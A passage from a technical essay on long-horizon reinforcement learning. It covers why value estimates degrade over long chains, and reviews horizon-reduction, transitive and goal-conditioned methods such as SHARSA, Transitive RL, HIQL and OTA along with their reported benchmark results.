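Here μ is the expected discounted number of visits to state *s\** after taking action *a* in state *s*. In the corridor, the stored μ from the first state to the tenth is 0.91. If the reward for leaving the tenth state rises from 1 to 5, the value of the first state rises to about 4.57 as soon as the agent learns of the change. An ordinary critic would have to propagate the change back one state at a time.

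The agent can learn to predict its future visits to states with a version of the TD rule, so these predictions also move back step by step. But it can learn them before it finds any reward. If it has walked an unrewarded corridor often enough, the first reward at the far end gives every earlier state a value at once.

The predictions are tied to a policy, though, and a new reward may call for a different one. *successor representations explained* describes an extension for this case, which summarises each reward function as a list of numbers, *z*, and trains a network to predict visits under the policy suited to that *z*. Given a new reward, the agent computes its *z* and gets both a policy and its values without further training, to the extent that the network's predictions are accurate.

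### When the agent finds a shortcut

TD learning can combine parts of different attempts. If one walk goes from A to B to a reward, and another goes from D through A to a dead end, D can still gain value because A has led to a reward before. TD learning has more difficulty with a new connection between places the agent already knows.

Suppose a side passage of four states branches off at the start of the corridor. It has always been a dead end, so all four states have a value of 0. Then the agent finds a door at the end of the passage that leads straight to the ninth state. With α = 1, the last state of the passage immediately gets a value of 0.98, but the entrance stays at 0 until the agent has walked the passage three more times. The main corridor looks better in the meantime, so the agent will walk the passage only by accident or as exploration.

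The successor representation doesn't help here, because it also predicts that the passage is a dead end. An agent with a world model only needs to add the fact that this door leads to the ninth state. Three imagined updates, working back from the door, then give the entrance a value of 0.95. The agent can take the shortcut on its next walk, which shortens the journey from ten transitions to seven.

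The agent still passes value back one state at a time, but it now does so in imagination. Imagined steps usually take far fewer resources than real ones, and the agent can take them without leaving its starting point. Searching ahead when it chooses an action could avoid even the imagined training, if the search reaches far enough.

A world model can also make the agent less likely to find the shortcut. Sutton and Barto opened a shorter path in a maze after 3,000 steps, and Dyna-Q never used it. Its model contained no such path, so more planning made the agent less likely to leave the old route. A modified agent that gave itself an imagined bonus for actions it hadn't tried recently did find the new path. A more sophisticated model might estimate how likely an untested door is to lead somewhere useful, and so give the agent a reason to try it.

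### A goal the agent has never reached

All these methods need a reward to start from. If the agent has never reached the end of a corridor, every entry in the table for that corridor is 0, and longer returns, traces and replay will leave them at 0. The successor representation needs information about which states bring reward and how to get to them. A world model might predict a reward at the far end, but only by extrapolating from other places.

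A neural network critic can extrapolate in the same way because it shares weights across states. Suppose an agent has walked many corridors in which a lit door at the end meant a reward of 1. When it enters a new corridor and sees a lit door ten steps away, its critic may give the first state a value of about 0.91, even though no value has moved back along this corridor. But the critic will give the same value if this door leads to an empty room.

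This works better when the new goal resembles old ones in the ways that matter. A critic could value the first steps of a ten-year research project because they look like the first steps of shorter projects that went well, whether or not they bring this project closer to success. Byrnes's linear sum behaves this way too.

Until the reward is due, TD learning only makes neighbouring estimates consistent, so it won't expose a mistake in them. If the critic wrongly gives the furthest state reached so far a value of 0.9, repeated training will move the values of earlier states towards discounted versions of 0.9. TD learning would also miss a mistake in a stored estimate that rises on schedule until the reward is due.

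## Why value estimates get worse as chains get longer

Value estimates on long chains are often still wrong at the end of training, for four reasons. Discounting gives a distant reward very little value, even if the critic makes no errors. The difference in value between a good action and a bad one shrinks, so a small error can reverse their order. Bootstrapping passes errors from one estimate to the next, so they build up with distance from the reward. Finally, an agent that never reaches the reward gets no signal to learn from.

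Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. For example, raising the discount factor γ makes distant rewards count for more, but errors also propagate further and a wasted step becomes a smaller share of the total value.

### Discounting and the cost of a wasted step

Suppose a reward of 1 lies *T* steps away. Its value now is γᵀ. If the agent wastes one step and then does everything right, the value is γᵀ⁺¹, so the mistake costs

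$$\gamma^{T} - \gamma^{T+1} = \gamma^{T}(1-\gamma)$$

Researchers call this kind of difference between actions an action gap. With the reward 1,000 steps away, the figures are:

| γ | Value of the first state | Cost of one wasted step | Cost as a share of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.00004 | 0.0000004 | 1% |
| 0.999 | 0.37 | 0.0004 | 0.1% |
| 0.9999 | 0.90 | 0.00009 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

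At γ = 0.99, the main problem is the discounted value itself. An immediate distraction with a reward of 0.0001 is worth more than twice as much as a reward of 1 at the end of the chain. More training won't help, because even a perfect critic would give the distraction a higher value. The agent is correctly maximising the discounted sum, but that may not be what its designer cares about. *Separating value functions across time-scales* (2019) gives the example of Atari games, where the aim is to collect the most points while staying alive. Designers often discount anyway because the undiscounted total can be hard to learn, but this risks training the agent towards a different goal.

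At γ = 0.999, the distant reward is worth much more than the distraction, and a wasted step lowers the value by about 850 times as much as before. But that loss is now only a thousandth of the value, so a critic accurate to within 1% can't reliably detect it.

Tuning γ won't solve this. In a chain of T steps, a wasted step lowers the value most when γ = T/(T + 1), which is almost exactly 0.999 for 1,000 steps. Even with the best γ for each length, a wasted step lowers the value by about 0.035 in a 10-step chain and about 0.0004 in a 1,000-step chain, so the gap shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the length of the chain.

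A designer could instead give the agent a reward of −1 for every step and not discount. A wasted step then always lowers the return by 1, but the first state has a value of about −1,000, so the critic still has to detect a difference of 0.1%.

These gaps are small because the agent can recover from the mistake. An action that permanently rules out the reward loses the whole 0.37 at γ = 0.999, which even a rough critic should detect. But small mistakes can add up to complete failure. If the critic doesn't rate saving today above saving tomorrow, the agent may put off saving every day and never buy the car.

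### When action gaps collapse

Lehnert, Laroche and van Seijen (2018), in *On Value Function Representation of Long Horizon Problems*, proved a general version of this result. They considered a set of states in which the agent can get from any state to any other, and measured the set's diameter, *D*. This is the number of steps that the hardest such journey takes on average if the agent travels as efficiently as it can. For rewards that are never negative, the largest action gap anywhere in the set satisfies

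$$\text{largest gap} \le (1-\gamma^{D+1})\,V_{\max}$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the highest value of any state in the set. The reasoning is that after any mistake, the agent can travel to the best state within about *D* steps, so the mistake costs no more than the delay. With a diameter of 10 and a highest value of 1, the largest possible gap is about 0.10 at γ = 0.99, 0.011 at 0.999 and 0.0011 at 0.9999.

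The gaps disappear in this way only if $V_{\max}$ stays bounded as γ approaches 1. A subgoal chain with a single reward at the end meets this condition, because the task ends once the agent collects the reward. If rewards keep coming forever, $V_{\max}$ can grow as fast as the other factor shrinks, and the gaps need not disappear.

Their other theorem concerns the whole set of value functions that could be optimal for some task. They measured the set's Rademacher complexity, which is high if the set contains functions that match random noise well. With rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$, they found

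$$\text{complexity} = \frac{R_{\max}}{2(1-\gamma)}$$

With $R_{\max}$ = 1, the complexity is 50 at γ = 0.99 and 500 at γ = 0.999. It doesn't depend on the number of states or actions. Lehnert and colleagues conclude that a large state space makes the optimal values harder to learn, whereas a long horizon also makes them harder to represent.

This theorem is less informative about subgoal chains than the one about action gaps. The complexity measure rises with the range of the values, as Lehnert and colleagues acknowledge, and all of the growth in the formula comes from that range. Multiplying every value by (1 − γ) would leave the best action unchanged and bring the complexity to $R_{\max}$/2 for every γ. In a task with a single reward of 1, the values never exceed 1 even without this rescaling. The difficulty that remains after rescaling is the precision required, which the action gaps already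 describe.

An experiment by Lehnert and colleagues supports the point about precision. In a 5 × 5 grid, an agent received a reward of 1 for each piece of fruit it collected. They calculated the correct value of all 1,386,375 states and trained neural networks to reproduce those values, so neither bootstrapping nor a failure to find the fruit could cause errors. The agent then moved to whichever neighbouring cell the network rated highest. It performed poorly at both low and high values of γ. When the network had a single hidden layer of 50 units, performance fell quickly once γ reached 0.8, while a larger network did well over a much wider range. Both networks were tiny by current standards, so the experiment can't show at which values of γ a modern critic would fail.

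Lehnert and colleagues recommend dividing the state space at its bottlenecks, which are states the agent must pass through to get from one region to another, and giving each region its own value function with a lower γ. In the savings example, owning the car is a bottleneck. One critic could cover the steps up to getting the car and another the steps from there to the job, and neither would need to predict rewards far in the future.

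This supports building subgoals into the value function. But a critic whose estimates stop at getting the car doesn't measure whether the car is worth having. Something else has to supply a value for the end of each region, which could be another learned critic or an explicit figure like the one Skade proposed. The theorem shows the benefit of dividing the problem, but not which way of valuing the parts is better.

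### Errors that build up through bootstrapping

Even if correct values would let the agent tell good actions from bad, the values it learns may be wrong. A neural network shares weights across states, so correcting one state's value also changes others, and some error usually remains. Bootstrapping then copies a state's error into the target for the state before it.

Suppose a 1,000-step chain has a reward of 1 and no discounting (γ = 1), and each update leaves the estimate 0.001 too high. The last state's estimate is then too high by 0.001, the one before it by 0.002, and the first state's by 1, as much as the reward. If each target instead covers 50 steps of actual reward, only 20 estimates lie between the first state and the end, so the first state's error is 0.02. These errors can change which action the agent chooses, because a network's errors are unlikely to be the same for every action.

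In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested whether this happens in practice using a "combination lock", a line of states with two actions in each. The correct action moves the agent forward one state, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. Every step gives a reward of -1 until the agent reaches the end. The correct actions follow no pattern, so the agent has to learn each one.

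The experiment compared two versions of DQN, a standard method that learns a value for every action in every state. The first version bootstrapped after every step and the second after every 64 steps. The locks had 256 to 4,096 states, so on the longest lock, value had to pass through about 4,096 estimates in the first version but only 64 in the second.

The design rules out the other causes. Park and colleagues set γ to 1, so there was no discounting. They supplied data that covered every state and both actions evenly, so the agent didn't have to find the goal. Both versions had the same correct values and the same action gaps.

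As the lock got longer, the one-step version's success rate fell faster than the other version's. Both versions had similar TD errors, so monitoring only the TD error would have revealed little of the problem. But the one-step version's values were much further from the correct ones, and they were less accurate farther from the end. Larger networks and slower learning helped the one-step version little or not at all.

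Park and colleagues trained each version on a dataset that suited it, because the 64-step version needed runs of 64 consecutive actions and the one-step version did worse on that data. This makes the comparison fair to the one-step method, though the conditions were not identical. The experiment is good evidence that bootstrapping errors build up in trained networks as well as in the arithmetic.

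### The cost of finding the reward

Without a dataset, the agent has to open the lock by trial and error. An agent that picks actions at random opens a lock with 20 decisions about once in a million attempts, because 2²⁰ is about a million. With 1,000 decisions, it has no realistic chance. But an agent that remembers which actions sent it back to the start can avoid repeating them, so it returns to the start at most 1,000 times and opens the lock within about 500,000 steps.

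A long horizon can matter even less when the same few states keep recurring. In a task with 10 states and 2 actions, the agent has only 20 state-action pairs to learn about, whether an episode lasts 100 steps or a million. If the results of actions are partly random, it has to try each pair many times, and small errors in the estimated probabilities matter more over a long episode. But a long episode also gives it more chances to try each pair. Park and colleagues cite theoretical papers from 2021 and 2024, both led by Zihan Zhang, as signs that the "curse of horizon" may not be fundamental. The 2021 paper's title claims an algorithm that escapes this curse.

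Results like these may not transfer to subgoal chains, where each stage usually involves new states. The number of states then grows with the chain's length, and the agent can't learn about stage 300 by repeating stage 3.

The theoretical results are much worse if the agent has too many states for a table and has to estimate value from features, the numbers it uses to describe a choice. One example is a tree in which every choice is left or right and, after 30 choices, exactly one of about a billion endings gives a reward of 1. With no discounting, the correct value is 1 for each choice on the path to the reward and 0 for every other choice.

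We can give every choice in the tree a feature vector of length 1 so that any two vectors are nearly perpendicular. The number of such vectors can grow exponentially with the number of features. Doubling the depth of the tree squares the number of endings but only about doubles the number of features required.

A linear critic, which computes a weighted sum of these features, can come close enough to the correct values to solve the task. If its weights at each depth are the features of the correct choice, the sum is exactly 1 for that choice and close to 0 for any other.

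The agent still has no quick way to find those weights. The designer fixed the features before placing the reward, so they contain no information about where it is. Every ending the agent tries gives a reward of 0 until it reaches the right one, which takes more than 500 million attempts on average. Each additional choice doubles this number.

Byrnes's model of valence is also a weighted sum. The right sum exists in this example, so the result doesn't show that a sum over concepts is too simple to guide an agent through a long chain. It also doesn't show that the agent will need exponential time on every task, because the example uses features that don't indicate where reward lies. Byrnes's concepts come from a world model that has learned from experience, and concepts such as "candy" or "a lit door" can be good evidence of where to find reward.

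The result shows that an agent can't always learn a set of weights in reasonable time, even if those weights would give roughly correct values. A linear value function needs either concepts that connect a new chain to something the agent has already found rewarding, or feedback earlier in the chain.

Storing instrumental estimates wouldn't solve this problem either. The world model would need to contain some information about where the reward is to give the correct first choice a higher value than the wrong one. If it had that information, it could also include reaching the reward in the plan, and an ordinary critic could rate that outcome.

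### Scaling up to a billion steps

Park and colleagues also tested whether more data would let agents learn long tasks. They used offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour without exploring for itself.

The experiments used four difficult simulated robotics tasks. In one, a robot arm has to move eight cubes into position. In two others, the arm has to solve versions of the puzzle Lights Out with 20 and 24 buttons. In the fourth, a humanoid robot has to walk through a giant maze. The agent receives a goal and gets no reward for partial progress.

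The datasets contained 1 million, 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion recorded steps, the largest being about 1,000 times the usual size. Scripted robots produced them by moving cubes, pressing buttons or walking around at random, independently of the goals the agents would later face. Park and colleagues also removed other likely obstacles, for example by giving the agents exact positions instead of camera images and leaving out test goals that might require them to go beyond the data.

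The comparison covered four standard methods. Flow BC imitates the recorded behaviour and learns no values. IQL and SAC+BC learn values by bootstrapping after every step. CRL learns to distinguish states that followed an action from unrelated ones, which gives it a value estimate without TD learning.

Other methods shortened either the value horizon or the policy horizon. *n*-step SAC+BC shortens the value horizon by bootstrapping after every 50 steps, or every 25 on the puzzles. A long policy horizon is difficult even with a perfect critic, because the policy has to learn which immediate action suits a goal that may be hundreds of steps away. Hierarchical flow BC makes this easier by using one policy to choose a nearby subgoal and another to reach it. HIQL also has two levels of policy but learns its values one step at a time.

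Park and colleagues designed SHARSA to shorten both horizons. It works as follows:

1. A policy that imitates the data proposes 32 subgoals, each 25 or 50 steps ahead.
2. A critic rates how good each one is as a step towards the final goal.
3. The agent selects the subgoal with the highest rating.
4. Another imitation policy chooses actions to reach it.

The critic learns the value of the behaviour in the data and bootstraps only once per subgoal. A variant called double SHARSA also generates 32 candidate actions at each step and uses a second critic to choose one.

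With 100 million recorded steps, the average success rates were:

| Method | Shortens | Eight cubes | 20-button puzzle | 24-button puzzle | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow BC | neither | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| IQL | neither | 0% | 20% | 13% | 17% |
| CRL | neither | 0% | 15% | 2% | 76% |
| SAC+BC | neither | 0% | 19% | 14% | 36% |
| *n*-step SAC+BC | value | 0% | 71% | 21% | 91% |
| Hierarchical flow BC | policy | 26% | 6% | 4% | 27% |
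| HIQL | policy | 8% | 9% | 9% | 76% |
| SHARSA | both | 36% | 96% | 64% | 53% |
| Double SHARSA | both | 22% | 94% | 72% | 68% |

The standard methods were more limited than their average scores suggest. Each task had five test goals, and on the 20-button puzzle, IQL reached one of them every time but never reached the other four. Even with a billion steps, all four standard methods scored 0% on the cubes and below 20% on both puzzles.

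Park and colleagues checked several other explanations. The same standard methods generally improved with more data when there were only two cubes or 16 buttons, which suggests that the scripted data was good enough to learn from. Making the SAC+BC network up to 35 times larger, at 591 million weights, helped on some tasks but didn't solve them. Changes to the learning rate, batch size and network design did no better overall, although several helped in the maze.

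The comparison between SAC+BC and its *n*-step version is the most informative about value estimates. Park and colleagues used networks of the same size and changed only the number of steps before bootstrapping, apart from tuning how closely each method imitated the data. Success on the 20-button puzzle rose from 19% to 71% with the *n*-step version, which is consistent with the combination lock result.

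On the cubes, though, *n*-step returns made no difference, while hierarchical imitation reached 26% without learning any values. The policy seems to have been the main obstacle there. SHARSA's critic helped somewhat at 100 million steps, but with a billion steps SHARSA fell to 21% and hierarchical imitation stayed at 27%. Nearly all of SHARSA's remaining successes came from one goal.

SHARSA wasn't the best method in the maze either, where *n*-step SAC+BC did much better. Park and colleagues say that only SHARSA and its variant achieved more than trivial success on all four tasks, but they acknowledge that no method mastered all the tasks and that more data sometimes made results worse.

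Because action gaps were small, Park and colleagues also trained the critics of SAC+BC and SHARSA with a loss that is more sensitive than the usual squared error to small differences between low values. When training SAC+BC's policy, they used the logit of the critic's value, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), instead of the value *p* itself, and found this crucial on long tasks. A 1% difference in value changes the logit by at least 0.01, however small the value is.

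SHARSA's critic gives each proposed subgoal a number that depends on the final goal, so it serves much of the purpose Skade intended for stored estimates. But the agent learns these ratings from recorded behaviour and computes them afresh each time, without reasoning explicitly about probabilities or storing the results. The puzzle results suggest that rating subgoals can be very useful on long tasks, but they don't show that the ratings have to be explicit or stored.

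SHARSA has only two levels, so it reduces the number of bootstrapped estimates by a fixed factor, and errors will build up again if the task is long enough. Park and colleagues ask whether a simple method could handle horizons of any length. Later work such as Transitive RL addresses this question by combining values for shorter stretches.

### Whether a shorter horizon loses information

Nidadala and Guthi (2026) argue in *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that shortening the horizon can make the best policy impossible to identify, even with unlimited data and a perfect network. They define horizon reduction as learning only from fixed-length segments shorter than the full episode, and build three small tasks where it fails.

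In one task, the agent chooses left or right at the start and then follows the same corridor. It gets a reward of 1 at the end only if it went left. If the training segments leave out the first choice and don't record it in later states, they look identical whichever way the agent went. No method that uses only these segments can learn to go left.

Another task gives a reward of 1 for each greedy action, but even one greedy action triggers a large penalty at the end. With 11 steps and a penalty of 100, always acting greedily gives a total of −89, while never doing so gives 0. An agent that adds up rewards over a short segment and ignores everything after it will act greedily.

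The remaining example has two separate corridors, only one of which ends in a reward. The agent's description of its surroundings is the same in both corridors until the last state, which never appears in the training segments.

Nidadala and Guthi call a problem "*H*-sufficient" if segments of length *H* contain enough information to identify the best policy. This requires that policies earning different totals over the full episode produce different segments. The proofs are simple, and the examples fail as described. Their relevance here depends on whether the methods that Park and colleagues tested discard information in the same way.

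With *n*-step returns, value estimates mostly don't get worse as chains get longer. An *n*-step target includes the critic's estimate of the rewards after the segment, which the greedy agent's truncated sum leaves out. Suppose that agent uses 5-step returns and its state records whether it has ever been greedy. After five greedy actions it has earned 5, and the correct value of its new state is −94, because it can still earn 6 before losing 100. The target is 5 − 94 = −89, so the critic can learn that being greedy is a mistake.

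The example with the hidden first choice even favours longer returns. If the corridor states don't record which way the agent went, a one-step critic gives them an average value and rates left and right equally. A return that covers the whole episode includes the final reward, so it distinguishes the two choices. "Horizon reduction" therefore has two nearly opposite meanings. Nidadala and Guthi shorten the experience that the agent can learn from, whereas *n*-step returns include more steps of actual reward in each target, which reduces the number of estimates between a state and the end.

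Nidadala and Guthi say that their results complement the scaling experiments. That seems right, but their warning applies to the assumptions behind SHARSA and *n*-step returns. Park and colleagues acknowledge that both assume the recorded behaviour is close to optimal over short segments. If the recorded robot took 50 steps to do something that needs 30, the target includes the 20 extra steps.

Subgoals can also lose information if their descriptions omit something that matters later. In the cube task, a goal specifies only the positions of the cubes, which is harmless as long as the way the arm moved them has no later consequences. But if the greedy task used the subgoal "reach step 10", with no record of whether the agent had been greedy, the critic would rate the subgoal the same either way. The rating would then give the policy that chooses actions no basis for avoiding greedy ones. Yudkowsky's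 steam-shovel example has the same leak.

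## Value functions that take a subgoal as input

A goal-conditioned value function takes a goal *g* as input along with the state, so it can estimate how useful savings are for buying a car, or for some other purpose the agent takes up later. An ordinary critic gives each state a single number that combines everything the state might lead to in the task the agent trained on, so the value of savings for any one purpose can't be read from it.

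Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 when it reaches *g* and nothing before that. The value is then

$$V(s,g) = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{\,T(s,g)}\right]$$

where $T(s,g)$ is the number of steps the agent takes to get from *s* to *g*. If it never arrives, the term counts as 0. Without chance events, an agent that takes a shortest route of *d* steps has a value of γᵈ. The value is also a probability: at γ = 0.99, V(s, g) is the chance of reaching *g* if each step carries a 1% chance that the whole attempt ends.

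A value function that takes a subgoal as input comes close to computing an instrumental estimate on demand. To find out how useful the car is for getting the job, the agent evaluates V(car, job). If it later wants to visit a sister in another town, it evaluates V(car, sister's town) with the same network. The agent stores no instrumental value for the car, and its ratings of all subgoals change as soon as its goal does.

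However, the function only estimates how reachable a goal is. Skade gave a subgoal a value of 50 because it had a 50% chance of leading to an end goal worth 100. V(s, g) could estimate the 50% chance, but the end goal's value of 100 has to come from elsewhere. The function's estimates can also go out of date, as an ordinary critic's values can.

Training can use a recorded walk even if the agent never reached the goal its designer cares about. The walk still shows how to reach every state along the way, so training can treat any later state as the goal. This is called hindsight relabelling. A walk of 1,000 steps contains about half a million pairs of an earlier and a later state, and each pair is an example of reaching a goal.

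### Building a long route from two shorter ones

TD learning can train V(s, g), but value still moves back one step at a time. In a follow-up to the scaling experiments, Park, Oberai and colleagues (2026), in *Transitive RL*, used a divide-and-conquer rule instead. The shortest route from *s* to *g* can't be longer than the shortest route through some midpoint *w*. Distances add up along a route, so the matching powers of γ multiply:

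$$V^*(s,g) \ge V^*(s,w)\,V^*(w,g)$$

The two sides are equal if *w* lies on a shortest route. The rule therefore gives a pair a value of 1 if *s* and *g* are the same state, γ if a single action leads from *s* to *g*, and otherwise the largest product over all midpoints. Skade's figures also multiply, so a 40% chance followed by a 50% chance gives 20%.

In a long corridor, the first round of updates gives the correct value to every pair of states two steps apart, the second to pairs up to four steps apart, and the tenth to pairs up to 1,024 steps apart. One-step TD learning needs about 1,000 rounds to cover the same distance. The midpoint doesn't have to be exactly halfway. Park and colleagues prove that with randomly chosen midpoints, the expected depth is at most ln *T* / ln(4/3), or about 24 for 1,000 steps.

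Less depth doesn't necessarily mean less error, because the product contains the errors of both halves. Suppose each update adds 0.01 steps too many to the estimated distance. After 1,023 one-step updates, the estimate for a 1,024-step route is about 10 steps too long. Joining halves gives the same error, because assembling 1,024 single steps into one route takes 1,023 joins.

Halving does much better than one-step updates if updates are less accurate for distant goals than for near ones. If each update adds an error of 1% of the distance it estimates, the total error is about 100 steps with halving and over 5,000 with one-step updates. Most joins in halving involve short distances, where the errors are small, so its advantage depends on estimating short distances accurately. Park and colleagues' method can give short segments more weight in training. This often helped on standard tasks,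 but they left it off for their three longest tasks.

When a neural network estimates the values, searching every state for the best midpoint will tend to pick one that the network overrates. Transitive RL therefore limits the search to states that lie between *s* and *g* on the same recorded trajectory. It also replaces the exact maximum with a loss that penalises low estimates more than high ones. Performance fell substantially when Park and colleagues instead drew midpoints at random from the whole dataset.

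They tested the method on three of the four tasks from *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, with a billion recorded steps for each. They left out the eight cubes because no method made real progress there without a hierarchy of policies. The average success rates were:

| Method | Giant maze | 20-button puzzle | 24-button puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step TD | 3% | 19% | 13% |
| Monte Carlo | 79% | 47% | 37% |
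| Transitive RL | 79% | 97% | 51% |

An episode in the maze can last 4,000 steps, so one-step TD learning's 3% there fits the earlier evidence that errors accumulate. But Monte Carlo, which learns how many steps the recorded trajectories took, did as well as Transitive RL in the maze. An *n*-step method also matched Transitive RL on all three tasks when Park and colleagues chose the best *n* for each task. Transitive RL's practical advantage is that it doesn't need this tuning. One of the five test goals on the 24-button puzzle remained out of reach for every method, including Transitive RL.

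### Lucky outcomes and routes nobody recorded

Park and colleagues assume that the same action in the same state always has the same result. *GTRL* (Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) shows that when this assumption fails, the rule still treats every recorded transition as something the agent can repeat at will, even though the agent chooses only the action and the result depends on chance.

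In their example, a teleporter sends the agent to one of two places with equal probability. The first is one step from the goal and the second is ten steps away. At γ = 0.99 the correct value is 0.938, but the rule gives 0.980, as if the teleporter always sent the agent to the closer place. More data won't correct this, because transitions to the closer place do occur in the data.

The divide-and-conquer rule can greatly overestimate the value of a chain where every stage might fail. Skade's two stages have a 40% and a 50% chance of success. If each takes one step and failure is final, the correct value is about 0.2, but the rule would give 0.98 because both successes appear somewhere in the data.

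Transitive RL also learns nothing about a pair of states that never appear on the same trajectory, because no recorded midpoint lies between them. This matters when the agent could reach a new goal by combining parts of several past trajectories. OGBench, a standard set of simulated robot tasks, tests this with "stitch" datasets. In the maze versions, each trajectory covers only four cells, and the agent may have to join up to eight trajectories to reach a goal. On five stitch tasks, Transitive RL succeeded 10% of the time on average, compared with 14% for plain imitation of the trajectories.

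Chowdhury and colleagues bring back one-step TD learning to fix both problems. A one-step target averages over the possible results of an action, and it needs only a transition and a goal, so it works for any pair. When a midpoint is also available, training uses the larger of the two targets. Relabelling tends to pick goals that were reachable only because of the result that happened to occur, and their method also corrects for this bias.

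The combined method reached 35% on the stitch tasks and 42% on four tasks with random teleporters, where Transitive RL scored 33%. On ten standard tasks without randomness, it scored 73%, against 55% for Transitive RL. These averages come from four training runs per task in a single preprint. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that pairs from different trajectories still depend on one-step updates. An agent therefore gets the full reduction in depth only on routes it has already seen from start to finish, not on a new chain of familiar pieces.

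### How hierarchical methods choose waypoints

Hierarchical methods use V(s, g) to choose subgoals as well as actions. An upper policy picks a waypoint, a state some way ahead, and a lower policy acts to reach it.

HIQL, one of the methods in the scaling experiments, uses the same value function to rate waypoints and the steps towards them. It rates a waypoint *w* by V(w, g) − V(s, g), which is how much closer the agent would be to the final goal *g* at *w* than at its current state *s*. It rates a step to the next state *s′* by V(s′, w) − V(s, w), which is how much closer that step brings the agent to the waypoint. The policy that chooses waypoints and the policy that chooses steps both imitate the recorded behaviour, giving more weight to choices with higher ratings.

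The lower policy receives only the waypoint, not the final goal. Skade worried about this situation, in which an agent works on a subgoal without thinking about what it is for. The lower policy keeps going because its designers built it to pursue whatever waypoint it receives. It has no competing motives, such as tiredness or a desire for candy, to weigh against the waypoint, so it doesn't need a stored value for the waypoint's usefulness. In Byrnes's model of the brain, every thought competes with others for motivation, so this solution isn't available in the same form.

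Waypoints help only if the upper policy chooses good ones. Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Option-aware Temporally Abstracted Value for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by replacing HIQL's upper policy with an oracle that always chose the next maze cell on the shortest route, while keeping the lower policy unchanged. HIQL had succeeded less than 20% of the time on many of the eight mazes, but with the oracle its success rate was around 90%. HIQL had therefore failed because its upper policy chose poor waypoints, since the lower policy was already good enough to reach better ones.

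The cause was that V(s, g) was unreliable for distant goals. Along a shortest route, the value should rise with every step. Ahn and colleagues followed near-optimal routes of 250 to 2,000 steps and found that HIQL's values rose steadily near the goal but fluctuated farther away. As a result, the agent sometimes rated a waypoint on the correct route as worse than its current position.

OTA treats a run of *n* recorded steps as a single step when it trains the upper policy's value function. When *n* is 20, a goal 2,000 steps away is only 100 updates away. This resembles an *n*-step return, except that OTA also counts and discounts the whole run as one step.

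The effect on the ratings can be large. Suppose γ is 0.99, each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching a waypoint brings the agent from 1,000 steps away from the goal to 975. An ordinary value function rises by only about 0.001, from nearly −100. If 15 steps count as one, the value rises by about 0.9, from −49.

Raising γ could produce the same proportional difference without combining any steps. Ahn and colleagues tried this on a maze where HIQL reached 4% of goals. With a higher γ, HIQL reached 3%, while OTA reached 75%. HIQL with the higher γ and OTA discount the distant goal by the same amount, but HIQL still bootstraps after every step. This suggests that the number of updates, more than the discounting, was the main obstacle in this maze. OTA's values also correctly ordered 97% of the waypoints along the right route, compared with 75% for HIQL.

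Success doesn't always follow the accuracy of the ordering this closely. In a giant maze with stitched data, HIQL had 91% of the waypoints in the right order but succeeded only 2% of the time. OTA had 94% in the right order and succeeded 37% of the time. Making *n* too large made the ordering less accurate, presumably because a long run hides useful detail.

### Passing value between subgoals

The waypoint methods recompute each rating whenever the upper policy needs it during training. Goal-space planning keeps a number for each subgoal. The agent works with a limited set of subgoals and learns two things about each nearby pair: the reward it collects on the way from *g* to *g′*, written $r(g,g')$, and the discounted chance of getting there, written $\Gamma(g,g')$. It can then calculate the value of every subgoal from the values of its neighbours:

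$$v(g) = \max_{g'}\left[\,r(g,g') + \Gamma(g,g')\,v(g')\,\right]$$

With a single reward of 100 at the end, Skade's chances of 40% and 50%, and no discount for delay, this gives his figures of 20 and 50. Each *v(g)* is therefore a stored instrumental estimate in the full sense. An ordinary state gets its value from the subgoals within reach, and the agent can use that value to train its critic.

Twenty subgoals 50 steps apart would cover a 1,000-step chain. When the reward at the end changes, the agent can correct all twenty subgoal values by working backwards through them once, instead of passing the change back through 1,000 states.

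An agent that uses goal-space planning, unlike Skade's, learns the chances from experience, so it has no basis for estimating them for an unfamiliar pair. It also depends on a suitable set of subgoals. If the set lacks "owns a car", the stored values can't guide the agent towards getting one. Ahn and colleagues note that planning over a graph of states, a closely related approach, adds a lot of computation and makes the agent more complicated.

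### From near goals to distant ones

An agent wouldn't need practice on distant goals if what it learned about near ones carried over. Suppose it can already reach any goal up to 100 steps away. The best first action towards a goal 200 steps away is also the best first action towards a waypoint halfway there. If the policy picks the same action for both, the agent starts correctly towards a goal it never trained on. The same argument then extends to goals 400 steps away, then 800. Researchers call this horizon generalisation.

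The stitch results for Transitive RL test this fairly directly. In the mazes, the value function trained only on pairs within the same four-cell recording, and the agent mostly failed to reach goals much further away. The training rule combines short routes correctly, but that didn't make the network's estimates correct for longer routes it hadn't trained on.

Kang, Kim and Oh (2026), in *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a standard network tends to give similar values to states with similar coordinates. In a maze, it therefore gives a high value to a state just across a wall from the goal, even if the route around the wall is long. In their plots, the values seemed to leak through the walls.

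Their method, published in May 2026, builds the value from a distance in a learned space:

$$V(s,g) = -\lVert \varphi_S(s) - \varphi_G(g) \rVert$$

One network, φ_S, places each state at a point in this space, and another, φ_G, places each goal. Training can move points on opposite sides of a wall far apart, so that the distance between them reflects the number of steps from one to the other. Because states and goals have separate networks, the distance from A to B can differ from the distance from B to A. This is useful, for example, when the agent can drop off a ledge but can't climb back up.

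Kang and colleagues train these values with one-step TD learning and add a penalty when the values of neighbouring states differ by more than a threshold. On one giant maze, the penalty raised success from 35% to 95%. A two-level policy like HIQL's then chooses waypoints and actions. The method had the best or equal best success rate on 20 of 22 OGBench datasets, including most of these:

| Task | HIQL | OTA | Latent-aligned |
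|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, giant maze, long recordings | 65% | 77% | 85% |
| Four-legged robot, giant maze, short recordings | 2% | 37% | 82% |
| Humanoid, giant maze, long recordings | 12% | 92% | 83% |
| Humanoid, giant maze, short recordings | 3% | 79% | 80% |
| Drawers, windows and buttons | 38% | 30% | 88% |
| Three cubes | 3% | 2% | 11% |

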